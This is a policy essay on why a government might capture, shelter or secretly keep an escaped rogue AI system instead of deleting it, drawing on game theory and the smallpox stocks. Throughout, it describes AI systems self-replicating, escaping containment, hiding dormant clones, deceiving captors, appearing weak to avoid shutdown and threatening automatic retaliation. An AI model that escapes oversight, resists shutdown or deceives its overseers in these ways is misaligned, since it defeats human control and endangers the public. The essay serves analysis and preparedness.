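# Why a State Might Capture a Dangerous AI System Instead of Disabling It

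## What capturing an AI system would involve

A rogue AI system is one that acts outside the control of its developer and of any other person or organisation. It still runs on physical machines in some state's territory, and the government there can have them switched off. The government can also capture the system, which means keeping it under the state's power instead of ending it. It can do this by letting the system keep running, seizing it or copying it in secret.

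Published plans for such an emergency tend to assume that governments will want to end it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides the response into two steps. Responders first cut the system off from the infrastructure it depends on, then eliminate the threat before anyone restores that infrastructure. Between these steps, the system may survive in confinement. Capture then becomes possible because the government holding the system must still decide whether to eliminate it. The paper does not discuss the geopolitics of that decision, except to note that a response across borders will require either coordination or violations of other states' sovereignty.

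### Weights, instances and chips

The part of an AI model worth capturing is a file containing billions of numbers, called the model weights. Developers train a model by adjusting these numbers until it performs well, so the file holds most of the value produced by training. To run the model, a user needs the file, fairly ordinary software, and chips with enough memory to hold the weights. Each running copy is called an instance. A user can run one instance or many thousands from the same file, up to the limit set by the supply of chips.

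The number of chips a model needs depends mostly on its size. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which anyone can download, has about 122 billion weights. At one byte each, they take up about 122 gigabytes and fit on a pocket drive. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) ran this model on two data-centre chips and smaller ones on a single chip, and showed that such models can break into a server, copy their own weights onto it and start a new instance there. Larger models need more hardware, so they depend more on data centres. Gruetzemacher lists data centres, networks, electricity, factories and robots among the things an advanced system must have to operate at global scale. A government can find and switch off all of these, though not without losses, and the system's dependence on them also gives a would-be captor a means of controlling it.

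### Going rogue, and losing control

People use the word "rogue" loosely. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) applies it to AI that acts outside human control or pursues goals that humans did not intend. The definition at the start of this section is narrower because it requires that nobody controls the system. Under this definition, a model that thieves have stolen and now operate for themselves is stolen property, however much harm it does, and it becomes rogue once it escapes their control too.

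The wider situation in which a state might capture an AI system is called loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term for cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, applies it when human oversight no longer adequately constrains an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with potentially catastrophic consequences. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) reviews existing definitions, finds no consensus, and proposes grading events by how severe they are and how hard they are to stop. A "deviation" does some harm and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded"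 loss of control does great damage and is difficult, though possible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, up to human extinction.

These distinctions matter because a state can capture an AI system only if control of it can be regained, even if doing so is difficult. Capture ends the loss of control if the state really does control what it has seized, though not in the way the developer would have liked. If the state only believes it has control, capture prolongs the loss, and the state may not find out for some time.

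A system can also go rogue without crossing a border. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (August 2026), Cotra wrote that within about six months the most advanced AI agents would probably be able to set up a lasting covert deployment inside an AI company. The host state would then be the developer's own, and its government would face the same temptation to capture the system, with fewer diplomatic complications.

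### Disabling, and the ways to capture

Disabling a rogue system means stopping every running instance and deleting every known copy of the weights. Even a government that only wants to delete the system may fail, because there may be copies it doesn't know about. A capable system is likely to run across many computers, so that, as Axios puts it, there is no single plug to pull. Gruetzemacher adds that a system working against its pursuers may have left dormant clones on other devices.

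Sheltering an AI system requires the least from a state. The government lets the system keep running on its territory, or refuses to shut down the machines it uses. Only the host state can do this. It needs no technical skill, because it only has to refrain from acting, and no strategic motive. In the *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, a fictional scenario that branches off from the better-known *AI 2027* forecast, self-replicating systems become so numerous that governments could eliminate them all only by shutting down most data centres, which no economy could bear. Many governments in the story make it a crime to pay or assist a rogue system, but a few welcome the additional labour. The scenario has about 100,000 rogue instances operating by November 2026, which is ahead of actual events, so it is useful for the mechanisms it describes but not reliable as a forecast.

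Seizing an AI system means taking its weights, or the machines that hold them, into state custody. The host state is best placed to do this, since its police can enter the building. A foreign intelligence service could break into the data centre over the network and copy the weights, perhaps without the host government ever noticing. It would then have a working copy but no legal power over the machines, and the original instances might well keep running. The thief would gain the use of the model, a point that *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) makes about stolen weights in general. The paper also recounts a scenario in which a leak of weights to a foreign power sets off a rush to copy and scale the system, with no matching effort on safeguards.

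A government can also shut down the instances, wipe the machines, and announce that it has done so, while secretly keeping a copy of the system in one file. This is the hardest form of capture for outsiders to detect, because inspectors who confirm that a particular disk is empty still can't rule out a copy on another. A host state could do it with a handful of technicians.

Those technicians may work for a company. A cloud provider, which rents out computing power, has administrative access to its own machines and may be the first to notice an unusual customer. The *Rogue Replication Timeline* describes a fictional case involving Agent-2, an American company's model. The US government sends Agent-2 out on autonomous cyber operations, and some instances rent computing power for themselves. One provider sees several accounts making large purchases in cryptocurrency and running programs that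 need an extraordinary amount of memory, and guesses what they are. Reporting them to the authorities would probably lead to confiscation without compensation, so the provider, or one of its employees, copies the weights and sells access on the dark web. Within a month of the deployment, anyone with enough chips can run Agent-2.

A sale of this kind makes capture much easier, though it is not strictly capture itself, because a company is not a state. A government that would hesitate to raid a data centre could buy the file from the provider or pressure the provider to hand it over quietly. The provider's incentives also affect whether the host government learns about the system at all.

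### How a model differs from an aircraft or a scientist

Comparing a captured AI system to the foreign aircraft and scientists that have long interested states is misleading in several respects.

Only one state at a time can have an aircraft, such as the American RQ-170 drone that fell into Iranian hands, and the same is true of a scientist who changes countries. But a state can copy a model's weights while the developer keeps its own file. The developer's country loses its exclusive hold on the model, which may matter a great deal, but it still has the model and may not know that anything has happened. For the captor, this removes a usual drawback of taking things, which is that the owner notices and wants them back.

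Capturing an AI system also achieves less than capturing an aircraft, because the system can be copied. The aircraft's former owner can no longer fly it, but capturing one copy of a rogue system leaves the other copies unaffected. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes an unleashed system spreading copies of itself across scattered data centres, and Air and colleagues conclude that responders have to disable every one. A state that has captured a copy can therefore still face danger from the others, including on its own networks. It can also keep its copy while helping in good faith to hunt for the rest. Capturing and disabling are mutually exclusive for the system as a whole, but not necessarily for a particular instance.

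The last difference is that a captured AI system, unlike an aircraft, may have aims of its own. A captured scientist has aims too, but governments know how to pay, threaten or imprison people, and it is much less clear that any of this would work on a rogue AI system. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that deterrence relies on an adversary that perceives threats, weighs consequences and changes its behaviour to avoid punishment, and that an uncontrolled AI bent on preserving itself may not share those incentives. The argument concerns states facing such a system from outside, but it applies at least as strongly to a state holding one. Gruetzemacher expects that a confined system could try to deceive or persuade its captors, or start itself up again elsewhere once they relaxed their precautions. These are inferences from how a capable system with its own aims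 might act, and nobody has yet observed one in a government's custody. Still, a state that captured such a system would have to consider whether the system was working against it.

### A rogue system in state B

Using a single imagined case makes the arguments easier to compare. A company in state A develops an advanced model and never publishes the weights, but a copy gets out. Some weeks later, engineers at a data centre in state B trace a set of strange accounts to instances of that model, which are renting machines with money they have earned online. No one, including the company, has control over them. The engineers tell their government. State A also finds out and asks state B to delete everything.

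B now has to choose with little information. It cannot tell how many other copies exist, or whether the instances have already prepared for discovery. It may not know how capable the model is, since the company in A has the best information on that. It does know that if it deletes the model as A asks, A will be the only state that has it, unless the company also destroys its own file. B may also suspect that a third state's intelligence service has already been inside the data centre.

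| B's choice | Instances in B | Weights in B | What A can observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disable | Stop | B deletes every copy it knows of | The activity from B ends |
| Shelter | Keep running | Stay on the provider's machines | The activity may continue, and B refuses or stalls |
| Seize | Stop, or restart under guard | Pass into B's custody | The activity ends, and B admits to holding the system or says nothing |
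| Comply in public, keep a copy | Stop | B wipes the provider's machines and hides one file | The same as if B had disabled the system |

A cannot tell the first and last rows apart. If B deletes everything, it will have trouble proving it, so A has reason to doubt B's word whatever B does. That doubt reduces B's reward for honesty and gives officials in A an argument for keeping, and perhaps using, their own copy.

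For simplicity, this case treats B as a single actor with enough chips to run the model it seizes. In practice, B's police, spies and technology ministry might each want something different, and whichever finds out first may decide what to do before the others know. A state without enough chips could still take the file, but it would have to store it, trade it or rent computing power abroad, which would expose the model to another party.

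### Would a state do it, and should it?

Whether B would capture the system is a separate question from whether capture would be wise. The first is a prediction about governments, and depends on what officials in B believe they are getting, how much they fear A or some other rival, and what states have done before when they could obtain something dangerous and useful. The second depends on what the system is actually worth to B and whether B can contain it. A government may capture a system that it would have done better to destroy, because it overestimates the system's value or its own ability to guard it. It may also delete a system that it could have studied safely, because it defers to A or lacks enough chips.

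There is no direct evidence on the first question. As of early December 2026, no public report is known of a state capturing an escaped AI system. The lack of reports is limited evidence, partly because a government that kept a secret copy would try to prevent any report. The known escapes have also offered little to capture. Misbehaving systems are fairly common, and *OpenAI Bots Go Rogue Again, This Time On US Government Sites* (Greenbaum, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google have all admitted to incidents. But Air and colleagues note that when Anthropic's Mythos model got out of its test environment, it did not transfer its weights. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that observers called the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face the first real-world loss of control. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*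 (2026), that incident ended with the developer quarantining the weights of the model chiefly responsible. No government is known to have faced B's situation, with a foreign company's runaway model on its own soil and a request to delete it. Any estimate of what B would do therefore has to come from the incentives it would face and from how states have handled other dangerous things that they could have given up.

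## The case for seizing the system as a strategic asset

When state A asks state B to delete the runaway model, some official in B will probably want to keep it. No known publication makes the case for keeping it in full, so this section reconstructs the argument a hypothetical official might make. The argument draws on familiar theories of international relations. Recent papers have applied several of them to the race to build advanced AI, and this section extends them to keeping a system that has escaped.

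### A capability that B may be unable to build

The official would first argue that the escape shows what the model can do. It got past a company's defences, earned money, rented machines and ran in B for weeks before anyone noticed. Unlike an arms seller's demonstration, none of this was staged for a customer. In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into outside organisations during tests of their hacking ability. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* similarly concludes that these incidents helped expose how capable the leading systems are, though it adds that they also exposed poor safeguards.

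Whether a model escapes depends on the strength of its containment as well as on its abilities. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Can AI actually go rogue* reports Cambridge researcher Gina Neff's view that the OpenAI incident revealed more about a weak testing environment than about any new ability. Her colleague Neil Lawrence found the breach impressive but within the known abilities of such models. For B, then, the escape sets a lower limit on the model's skill at hacking and hiding, which would also make it hard to hold, but gives little information about whether it can design a missile or run a ministry.

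B may also have no other way to get such a system. It may lack the chips, researchers or money to train one, and access bought from abroad can end without notice. Csernatoni and Pawlak, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, describe a 2026 US export-control directive that made Anthropic suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, including those it employed, which in effect disabled the models for every customer. Access returned within three weeks, but an official in B could fairly conclude that Washington can cut off access to American AI at any time. Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend* defines "AI coercion" as one country's use or withholding of AI systems, networks and hardware to influence another, and ranks it above dependence on oil or semiconductors as the next great strategic liability.

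No one abroad can switch off a file in B's custody. But the chips that run it probably come from abroad, so B would still depend on foreign hardware. B could also download an openly published model, which might be weaker but would not cause a dispute with A or require B to control a system that had already evaded one owner.

### If B deletes, only B disarms

The official's most persuasive point is probably that if B deletes the model, the company in A will still have its copy, and a third state's spies may have one too.

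This is a case of the security dilemma, which Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, defined as the tendency of policies that make one state more secure to make others less so. A later article, *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, explains that the idea mattered so much because it shows how states with compatible goals can still compete and even fight. In B's case, the dilemma can arise even if neither state wants a conflict. A keeps the weights because its company sells access to the model. B sees a rival with a powerful hacking tool and keeps a copy to be safe. A then sees a hostile government holding stolen technology and prepares accordingly.

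Jervis also argued that the dilemma is milder when defence has the advantage over offence, and when other states can tell a defensive posture from an offensive one. Model weights make the second condition hard to meet, because B could use the same file to find and repair flaws in its own power grid or to find and exploit flaws in A's. The evidence is less clear on whether defence has the advantage, since a state that finds a flaw can either patch it or attack it.

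The official's argument also relies on relative gains, the idea that a state cares about both its own capability and how that capability compares with a rival's. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) applies this idea to an AI arms race, defining a state's security as its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ measures the intensity of the rivalry. The paper uses this formula to argue that a state that pauses for safety becomes less secure if its rival continues.

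The same formula can be applied to B's decision using invented numbers. Suppose any state with the model has a capability of 10, and A and B would each have a capability of 6 without it. B's security would then be as follows.

| Outcome | Weak rivalry (ψ = 0.5) | Moderate rivalry (ψ = 1) | Intense rivalry (ψ = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| B deletes, A keeps | 1 | −4 | −9 |
| Both keep | 5 | 0 | −5 |
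| Both delete | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| A deletes, B secretly keeps | 7 | 4 | 1 |

Keeping the model adds 4 to B's score whatever A does and however intense the rivalry, which is the official's case for keeping it. But the table also supports a deal, because when the rivalry is intense, both states do better if both delete than if both keep. Each minds the other's gain more than it values its own. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by cheating on an agreement that would benefit both. Intense rivalry also makes misplaced trust more harmful. If B deletes and A cheats, B loses 6 points in the last column, compared with 2 in the first. Jervis likewise found cooperation more likely when being exploited does little harm and each side expects the other to cooperate.

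Governments might still manage to eliminate every copy of a dangerous system. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) opens with a hypothetical in which a rogue system copies itself to many rented servers and causes hundreds of deaths, and the international community shuts down and deletes every copy. B's official would ask who had verified that no copies remained. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* notes that advanced AI is developed inside commercial clouds, which makes it far harder to monitor than nuclear weapons.

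A more basic weakness in the argument from a rival's copy is that A's copy does nothing to make B's copy safe. A missile in B's silo may deter A from launching its own and won't launch itself, but a rogue system in B's custody might act against B. Two states that each hold such a system therefore have two containment problems and no guarantee of a balance. The formula obscures this because it counts everything the captured system can do as B's capability, including anything the system does to B.

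A would also know the model better than B. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites extensive evidence that adversaries can manipulate the leading AI systems with clever inputs. A has the same weights, so it could look for inputs that make its own copy misbehave and then try them on B's. B could do the same to A, but A's company trained the model and has had longer to study it.

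### Acting before the gap widens

A state has a preventive motive when it prefers to act now because it expects to be weaker later. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, summarises an explanation of this motive by the political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell. A state that is growing stronger cannot convincingly promise to honour a bargain once it could demand a better one, so its weakening rival may decide to act before the balance shifts further.

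Some officials may fear a very large shift in power. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses the possibility that one country, most likely the United States, gets powerful AI well before the rest. Some writers believe this could give that country a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning it could secure the outcomes it wants across all levers of power and keep that position indefinitely. The paper treats whether this is technically possible as deeply uncertain, but argues that foreign governments may increasingly worry about it anyway, including that the leading country would use its advantage to threaten their countries' survival.

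The same argument applies to capturing a model. A could offer B something for deleting its copy, such as money, access to future models, or a promise never to use AI against it. But B would lose its bargaining power once it deleted the copy, and A's promise would then depend on A's goodwill while A grew stronger. B is also unlikely to get another chance to capture a model, since A's companies will tighten their security.

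Mohseni's model is about humans and AI, but one of its results supports the other side of this argument. When the weaker party halts a change that could have benefited both, a binding commitment on how to divide the benefits later would have avoided the loss. If A could bind itself, for example by placing something valuable under B's control, B would have less reason to keep the weights.

Capture also gives A a reason to strike preventively once it suspects that B is about to run the model. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* warns that a lead of several months could bring a massive strategic advantage and could prompt strikes on a rival's AI infrastructure. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* says that rivals may act on mere rumours of a breakthrough.

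Data centres are already targets. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* describes Iranian drone strikes in March 2026 that damaged three Amazon Web Services facilities in the Middle East. The strikes cut power and set off fire-suppression systems, which caused water damage. Those facilities held no captured AI system. A government would have a much stronger reason to attack a data centre that it believed held one, and some strategists would make the threat of sabotage explicit.

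B's official could answer that a hidden model can't be bombed. B could hide a copy on a disk in a safe, but the copy would give B no capability while it stayed there. To use the model at scale, B has to run it on many chips, which need buildings and electricity that satellites and spies can find. The copy would also fall behind, because A's company will go on training better models. A captured copy closes the gap with A as it stood on the day of the escape, and after that B would have to improve the model on its own.

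### Shared harm and private gain

Colleagues will object that the system is dangerous to everyone. The official can agree, but argue that if copies elsewhere are going to cause a disaster, they will do so whether or not B keeps one, while B gets the benefits of its own copy.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds a similar pattern in the race to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks. The winner gains so much that coming second is very bad, so waiting has little value. A catastrophe would fall on every player, so that loss cancels out when a state compares moving first with moving second. Each state can therefore understand the danger and race anyway. Timing adds to the incentive to race. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* observes that strategic defeat looks immediate to a state, whereas harm from AI that pursues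 the wrong goals lies in the future, when the present ministers may have left office.

A risk cancels out of B's decision only if B cannot change it. The danger from copies in other countries cancels out, at least if keeping a copy doesn't hinder the search for them, but B must still count the danger from its own copy. That copy would also be closer to B's networks than to anyone else's, so a containment failure would probably harm B more than other countries.

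*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reaches a more hopeful result from the same kind of model. It uses game theory to examine whether pausing the development of superintelligence would go against a state's own interest, and finds that this depends mainly on how much harm losing control would cause. If governments believe the harm would be great enough, restraint becomes the selfish choice. According to the paper, there is little strategic room for such a pause at present, but there are signs that the perceived harm is rising. The official's argument could therefore fail without anyone in B's cabinet becoming less nationalistic, if they came to think the captured system was more likely to hurt B.

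### A warning from an interested party

B has heard about much of this danger from A, which would benefit if B deleted the model. The official could suggest that A is exaggerating to keep a monopoly, or that the "escape" was an intelligence operation that A now wants to cover up. This argument is a reconstruction, but similar suspicions appear in fiction and in exercises. *What if Agent-4 breaks out*, which compares several stories about escaped AI, describes one in which an attempt to lock down the internet fails partly because some governments call it a Western provocation and an act of war. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a RAND exercise about a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, in which players favoured incompatible responses depending on whom they blamed. The players were simulating the US government, and a government in B's position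 would have less information and more reason to be suspicious.

A's interest in the answer doesn't make the warning false. B also has its own evidence, because its engineers found the accounts and can read the logs. And B can ask A to back the warning by giving something up. A could let B's experts see the records of the model's safety tests, although its company would hate to hand them over. A could also destroy its own copy under inspection, which would end the monopoly B suspects it of protecting and make the warning much easier to believe. If A refused all of these requests, B's doubts would be reasonable.

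### States that are behind, under sanctions or at war

These arguments should carry less weight with a rich and secure state, which has a lot to lose from a containment failure and has other ways to get good AI. A state that expects to lose a war may be more willing to take the risk, since it already faces a bad outcome.

The most relevant published account is *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026), which covers civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts outside direct confrontation between great powers. One data set recorded 61 active conflicts involving states in 2024, the most since its records began in 1946. The paper suggests three ways such wars might make loss of control more harmful.

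War leaves leaders short of time and resources, so they may deploy capable AI without the safety work that would slow deployment. A long war also drains a fragile state of administrators and officers, and its government may let AI systems take over intelligence work, coordination and decisions that people used to handle. Outsiders may also struggle to notice a problem in a war zone, trace it to an AI system, or get in and shut the system down, because no one has uncontested jurisdiction or physical access.

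Kempkey and colleagues assume that smaller powers would get advanced AI through arms racing, general progress or openly released models. They don't discuss capture, but seizing a runaway system on its own soil would give a smaller power another route, and the three pressures would apply to it with little change. A government at war would be in a hurry to use the model, would have staffing gaps for the model to fill, and would be hard for A to inspect.

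Sanctions might also give a state a reason to seize the system, though the paper does not examine this motive. A sanctioned state cannot easily buy access to foreign models, and A has fewer penalties left to threaten it with. But a sanctioned state is also short of chips, so it might get more from letting the system run on machines the system already rents than from seizing a file it can't run.

The authors call this part of their paper its most speculative, put no numbers on it, and give reasons to expect the opposite. The argument assumes that leaders fear defeat more than they fear a misbehaving AI, and that safety reduces speed or performance. Neither assumption is necessarily true, and war can make commanders more cautious about unpredictable systems, because a failure in battle can be ruinous. That caution should be greater for a model already known to have escaped its owner. The argument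 from desperation therefore looks strongest for a government near defeat, and considerably weaker for one that is only behind in technology.

### Shelter by bargain

A system that can negotiate might approach B before B finds it. *What if Agent-4 breaks out* summarises one story in which an escaped system contacts the US president with demands, presumably for computing power, wealth and perhaps materials for robots. Such a system could also offer things in return, and B could shelter it without taking custody of its weights.

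An AI system's most obvious offer to a state is cyber operations. In the fictional *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, about a fifth of rogue instances conduct cyberwarfare, using initial resources from states. They appeal to governments because their country of origin is hard to trace, they take risks that human operators would avoid, and they cover some of their own costs. A system could also offer a state money or research. In return, the state would have to provide machines and electricity and keep the police away.

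Nobody is known to have analysed such a bargain between a state and a rogue system. The closest work is about deals that AI developers might make with systems whose goals conflict with theirs. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* treats a deal as depending on what each side gains and how far each can trust the other. These four factors multiply, so if any of them is zero there is no deal. The post also suggests a sanctuary for escaped systems that would rather retire on an allowance than try to take over. The deals it discusses are meant to make a takeover less likely, whereas B would want an advantage over A, so the post's conclusions apply only partly to B.

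B would need the least trust for goods it could check on delivery. It can confirm that money has reached an account, spend an afternoon testing a method of breaking into a given program, or have a computer check a mathematical proof. B would have to discount anything it could verify only later, and it might never be able to verify some promises, such as not spreading to other countries or not making A the same offer. Many valuable goods fall between these cases. Software, for example, may do what B asked but also contain a backdoor for the system that wrote it.

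The stronger the system, the less B could rely on its promises. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* concentrates on AI systems too weak to have a good chance of taking over, because these have few better options than a deal. A system that could take over might demand a substantial share of control over the future. B may therefore struggle to find a system that is strong enough to change the balance with A but weak enough to keep needing B's protection. B may also be unable to tell whether a system is weak or strong. Mohseni shows that if people would shut down any AI they knew to be highly capable, and hiding is easy enough, every highly capable AI does better by appearing weak.

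The system would also doubt the deal, because it has no legal standing in B and no court to enforce the agreement. B could take what it wanted and then seize the machines. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* argues that an AI should doubt the value of any money it cannot spend at once, and may struggle to tell a real offer from a trick. A cautious system would therefore ask for payment in advance, or keep copies in other countries as insurance. Payment in advance would mean more computing power, which is the payment most likely to make the system dangerous. And if thousands of instances are running and they act on different goals in different settings, a bargain with one may not bind the others.

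How much B could extract would depend on how much the system needed B. In Mohseni's model, an AI indifferent to its human partners gives up at most the share of its output that it would lose without them. A system that would lose a tenth of its output by leaving B would give up no more than a tenth to stay. It might give up even less, because any country with data centres can sell computing power, and competing suppliers would accept smaller shares. B could demand a large share only if other governments were shutting the system out, so the more A succeeded in disabling it elsewhere, the more B could demand as the last willing host.

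Those terms would hold only while the dependence lasted. Each month of shelter would give the system more money, more machines and more knowledge of B's networks. As it grew stronger, it could no more bind itself to the old terms than A could. A system that could make binding commitments would pose another problem. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that the ability to commit credibly, which helps parties cooperate, also makes extortion possible. A sheltered system could arrange for damage to follow automatically if B switched it off, and then tell B about the arrangement.

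## The case for keeping a copy to study and the case for deleting every copy

Some officials in state B may want to keep the runaway model so they can investigate it, a reason unrelated to rivalry with state A. They would stop every instance and delete all the weights they found except one copy, which they would keep offline under guard. Others in the same government would want to delete that copy too.

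### What investigators could learn from a copy

B's investigators would first want to know whether the model escaped by itself, a thief released it, or A sent it. The answer affects what B does next, as it did for the players in the RAND exercise that Smith and colleagues describe. With a copy, investigators could run the model in a replica of the company's network and see whether it tries to leave without being told to.

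A copy could also help defenders find the other instances. By watching it hide in a sealed test network, they might learn which machines it tends to choose and what traces it leaves. Somani and colleagues consider firewalls and malware detection essential but possibly insufficient in a loss of control, so defenders may need new tools, which they could test realistically on the copy. Studying the copy might also show why the model went rogue, which matters because A's company may be training its next model by the same methods.

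Computer security firms already collect samples of malicious software to study. They run the samples on isolated machines, record what happens, and share the results so that other computers can detect the same software. Gruetzemacher notes that most plans for a loss of control follow the steps in a standard guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in which responders analyse an attack before they contain and eradicate it. AI developers sometimes keep samples too, as OpenAI did with the weights it quarantined after the Hugging Face attack.

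Comparing a model with malware makes keeping a copy look safer than it is. Typical malware does one job, and analysts can usually work out what it is by reading the code, but nobody can read a model's weights in the same way. The skills that make a model dangerous also make it valuable, whereas malware is of little use to anyone except a criminal. A capable model might also realise that it is being studied in a laboratory, which malware doesn't.

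### What B could keep instead

Much of the evidence about an escape lies outside the weights. B's data centre has logs of what the instances did, the notes they saved, the programs they wrote and the accounts they paid from. B can keep all of this and still delete the model.

The company in A also has the original weights. Unless the system has retrained itself, B's copy is identical, and the company could run any experiment B has in mind. Investigators can search for exact copies using only a fingerprint of the file, a short string of characters computed from its contents. Nobody can rebuild the model from the fingerprint. This method fails if the system has compressed, altered or split its weights, because a changed file has a different fingerprint.

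B therefore has the strongest forensic reason to keep the weights when the system has changed itself since leaving the company. B also has a fair reason to keep them if A won't share its findings, since A's company may be liable for the escape and would be investigating itself. Usually, though, B could learn most of what it needs from the logs and A's cooperation.

### Why some would delete every copy

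Every extra copy raises the chance that one escapes. Suppose, for illustration, that a guarded copy has a 1% chance of escaping each year. One copy kept for ten years then has about a 10% chance of escaping. If five states each keep one for ten years, the chance that at least one escapes is about 40%. Other states may keep copies too, because B would find it hard to claim a right to study the system and deny them the same right.

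The risk also rises once the research begins, because researchers have to run the model and give it something to act on to learn how it behaves. An experiment on how it escapes needs something that looks like a way out. The more realistic the experiment, the more they learn and the more harm a mistake could do. They might also draw the wrong conclusions, because models may behave differently in tests than in real use, as Somani and colleagues warn.

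A research copy can become a weapon without anyone outside the building knowing. If researchers use the model to list flaws in B's power grid for repair, and A uses the same equipment, they also have a list of targets in A's grid. The same staff could do defensive and offensive work on the same chips, and a change of government or a worsening dispute with A might be enough to move them from defense to offense.

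Those who want to keep a copy reply that B may not be able to delete every other copy. If some survive, B will have to face them without having studied the one it captured.

### What it takes to disable a system everywhere

Gruetzemacher sorts responses into three classes by how much infrastructure they disrupt. Class 0 covers measures that affect no more than a single data centre. Axios describes one example, OpenAI's new emergency procedure. When a monitor flags an agent, staff must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. In Class 1, authorities shut down groups of data centres or parts of the network. In Class 2, they shut down electricity and industrial production over wide areas, which would probably disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. Gruetzemacher would reserve Class 2 for cases in which humanity is about to lose power over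 its future.

If the system is working against its pursuers, responders move up through these classes and keep each measure in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. Verification may be very hard, because the dormant clones that Gruetzemacher warns of could come with a small program that follows the news and restarts the system when the emergency ends. The surest remedy would be to leave the networks off indefinitely or replace the hardware, but Gruetzemacher doubts that any society would do this unless the damage was already close to existential.

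*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper (Vermeer, 2025), examines the most extreme case, in which a rogue system has spread or will soon spread worldwide and threatens imminent catastrophe. It considers three things the United States might do alone and at short notice.

One way to disable a dangerous AI system is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, producing electromagnetic pulses that can damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that it might take about 150 explosions to cover a tenth of the world's land with pulses strong enough to do this. Buildings would shield many computers, but the damage to power grids could be enormous. Other nuclear states might also mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate.

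Another option is to shut down the internet. This might slow the system's spread, but the internet has few central points of failure, and a capable system might find other routes. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the system. People would still have to find and delete the copies, without the internet to coordinate the work.

The last option is to release specialised AI programs that compete with the rogue system for computing power, or find and delete it. Vermeer thinks these programs are more likely to work than the other options, and they would do less damage to everyone else. But they are highly speculative, and a program with enough freedom to defeat the rogue system might itself escape control.

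Vermeer concludes that none of these tools is likely to be reliable, and that governments should focus on prevention and on planning together before a crisis. He deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre, which would probably be better wherever responders can identify the target. B can do this during the first weeks, when it has found the instances in one building. The paper's bleak findings would apply to B later if copies spread.

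### How the cost of disabling feeds the wish to capture

The harder it is to disable a system everywhere, the more reasonable capture looks. A minister who must choose between blacking out a region and announcing that the system is in safe custody will be drawn to the announcement. The minister would be blamed for the certain and visible harm of a blackout, while the harm from a captured system may never come.

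Doubt about the other copies has a similar effect. If some are probably dormant abroad, officials can argue that deleting B's copy achieves little and removes the best means of finding the rest. They might also propose using the captured copy to hunt for the others. Vermeer doubts that a hunting program could both match a rogue system and stay under control. B's copy would match it because it is the same model. But B would be releasing a system that has already escaped once, with orders to break into other computers.

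These arguments conflate finding unknown copies with deleting a known one. Finding unknown copies may be ruinously expensive, but B can wipe the disk in its custody in minutes. The difficulty of the search justifies keeping that disk only if the disk helps with the search, which is the forensic case again. Even then, it justifies keeping the disk only until the search ends.

### The smallpox stocks

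Governments have had to make a similar choice about smallpox. The disease killed about 30% of the people it infected, and *Smallpox Still Haunts Scientists* estimates that it killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century. A vaccination campaign led by the World Health Organization (WHO) ended it. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977, and WHO's member states declared the disease eradicated at the World Health Assembly in May 1980.

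According to *Smallpox, Monkeypox and Other Human Orthopoxvirus Infections*, 75 laboratories held the variola virus, which causes smallpox, in 1975, but only two officially did by 1984, one in Moscow and one in Atlanta. In 1986 a WHO committee noted that scientists could keep studying the virus's genes without the live virus by copying them into bacteria in a harmless form. This resembles B keeping the logs and the fingerprint but not the weights.

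In 1994 the committee recommended destroying the remaining stocks. Kreeger's *Smallpox Extermination Proposal Stirs Scientists* reported that all ten members agreed that the dangers of biological warfare or an accidental outbreak outweighed the benefits of research. The Assembly accepted the recommendation in 1996 and set a date. WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2001) describes the first postponement, a few weeks before the deadline. WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019) and the web page of its *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)* cover the later decisions.

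| Year | What the World Health Assembly decided |
|---|---|
| 1996 | Destroy the stocks on 30 June 1999 |
| 1999 | Keep them temporarily, until 2002 at the latest |
| 2007 | Hold a major review of the research in 2010 |
| 2011 | Reaffirm that the stocks should be destroyed, but set no date |
| 2016 | Discuss destruction again in 2019 |
| 2024 | Keep the virus for research, and review this by 2029 |

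Twenty-seven years after the first deadline, both official stocks still exist. The Russian one is now at VECTOR, a state laboratory in Siberia.

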